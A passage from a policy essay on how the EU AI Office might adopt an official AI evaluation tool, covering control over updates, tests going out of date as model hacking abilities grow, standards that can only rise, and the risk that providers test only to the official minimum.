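The AI Office can avoid most of this problem by adopting the tool without giving AISI control over how the EU uses it. The Office could keep its own copy of a fixed version, decide which updates to accept, publish its reasons and hear objections from providers. The EU has relied on a foreign government's measure before. Its 2019 rules for the Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers at the external border, require authorities to check fingerprint quality with a metric defined by NIST. This approach works for open software and public tasks, but not for AISI's private cyber ranges, which the EU could neither inspect nor maintain.

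### Whether an official tool would freeze the state of the art

Official tests can go out of date quickly. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it regularly, such as every two years. At AISI's February estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 34-fold over two years. A test that was hard when the Code named it would be trivial long before the next review. Tests should therefore be named in guidance, which the AI Office can change quickly, and each should have an expiry date.

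*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group ARI for an American federal law, offers a partial safeguard. A regulator would set standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower them. This rule would stop the backsliding that the EU's definition of best practice permits, but the whole plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

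But a rule that standards can only rise has to specify what must not fall. If it protects a requirement to run forty particular machines, companies will go on running them after every model can solve them all. A better requirement would be that a provider's setup bring out at least as much of an open-weight model's ability as the best public procedure does. That requirement would become stricter as public methods improved, and providers could still use any method that met it.

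### Whether developers would do the minimum

Providers may also concentrate on whatever the official tool measures. A company that runs 200 tests before each release might learn that the AI Office looks closely at only 40 of them, which would give a manager with a deadline a reason to cut the rest. NAAIMES warns that automating a test also creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. A machine can easily score whether a model captured the flag in a cybersecurity exercise, but not whether it manipulated a voter over several weeks.

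The Code partly guards against this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, which no fixed list of tests can satisfy. The AI Office's private tests should also help, because a provider cannot prepare narrowly for tasks it has never seen. A minimum would do some good even if every provider did only what it required, since some would otherwise test less. The main danger is that the most careful companies reduce their testing to the minimum. To discourage that, the AI Office could ask each provider which tests it has dropped since its previous model, and why.
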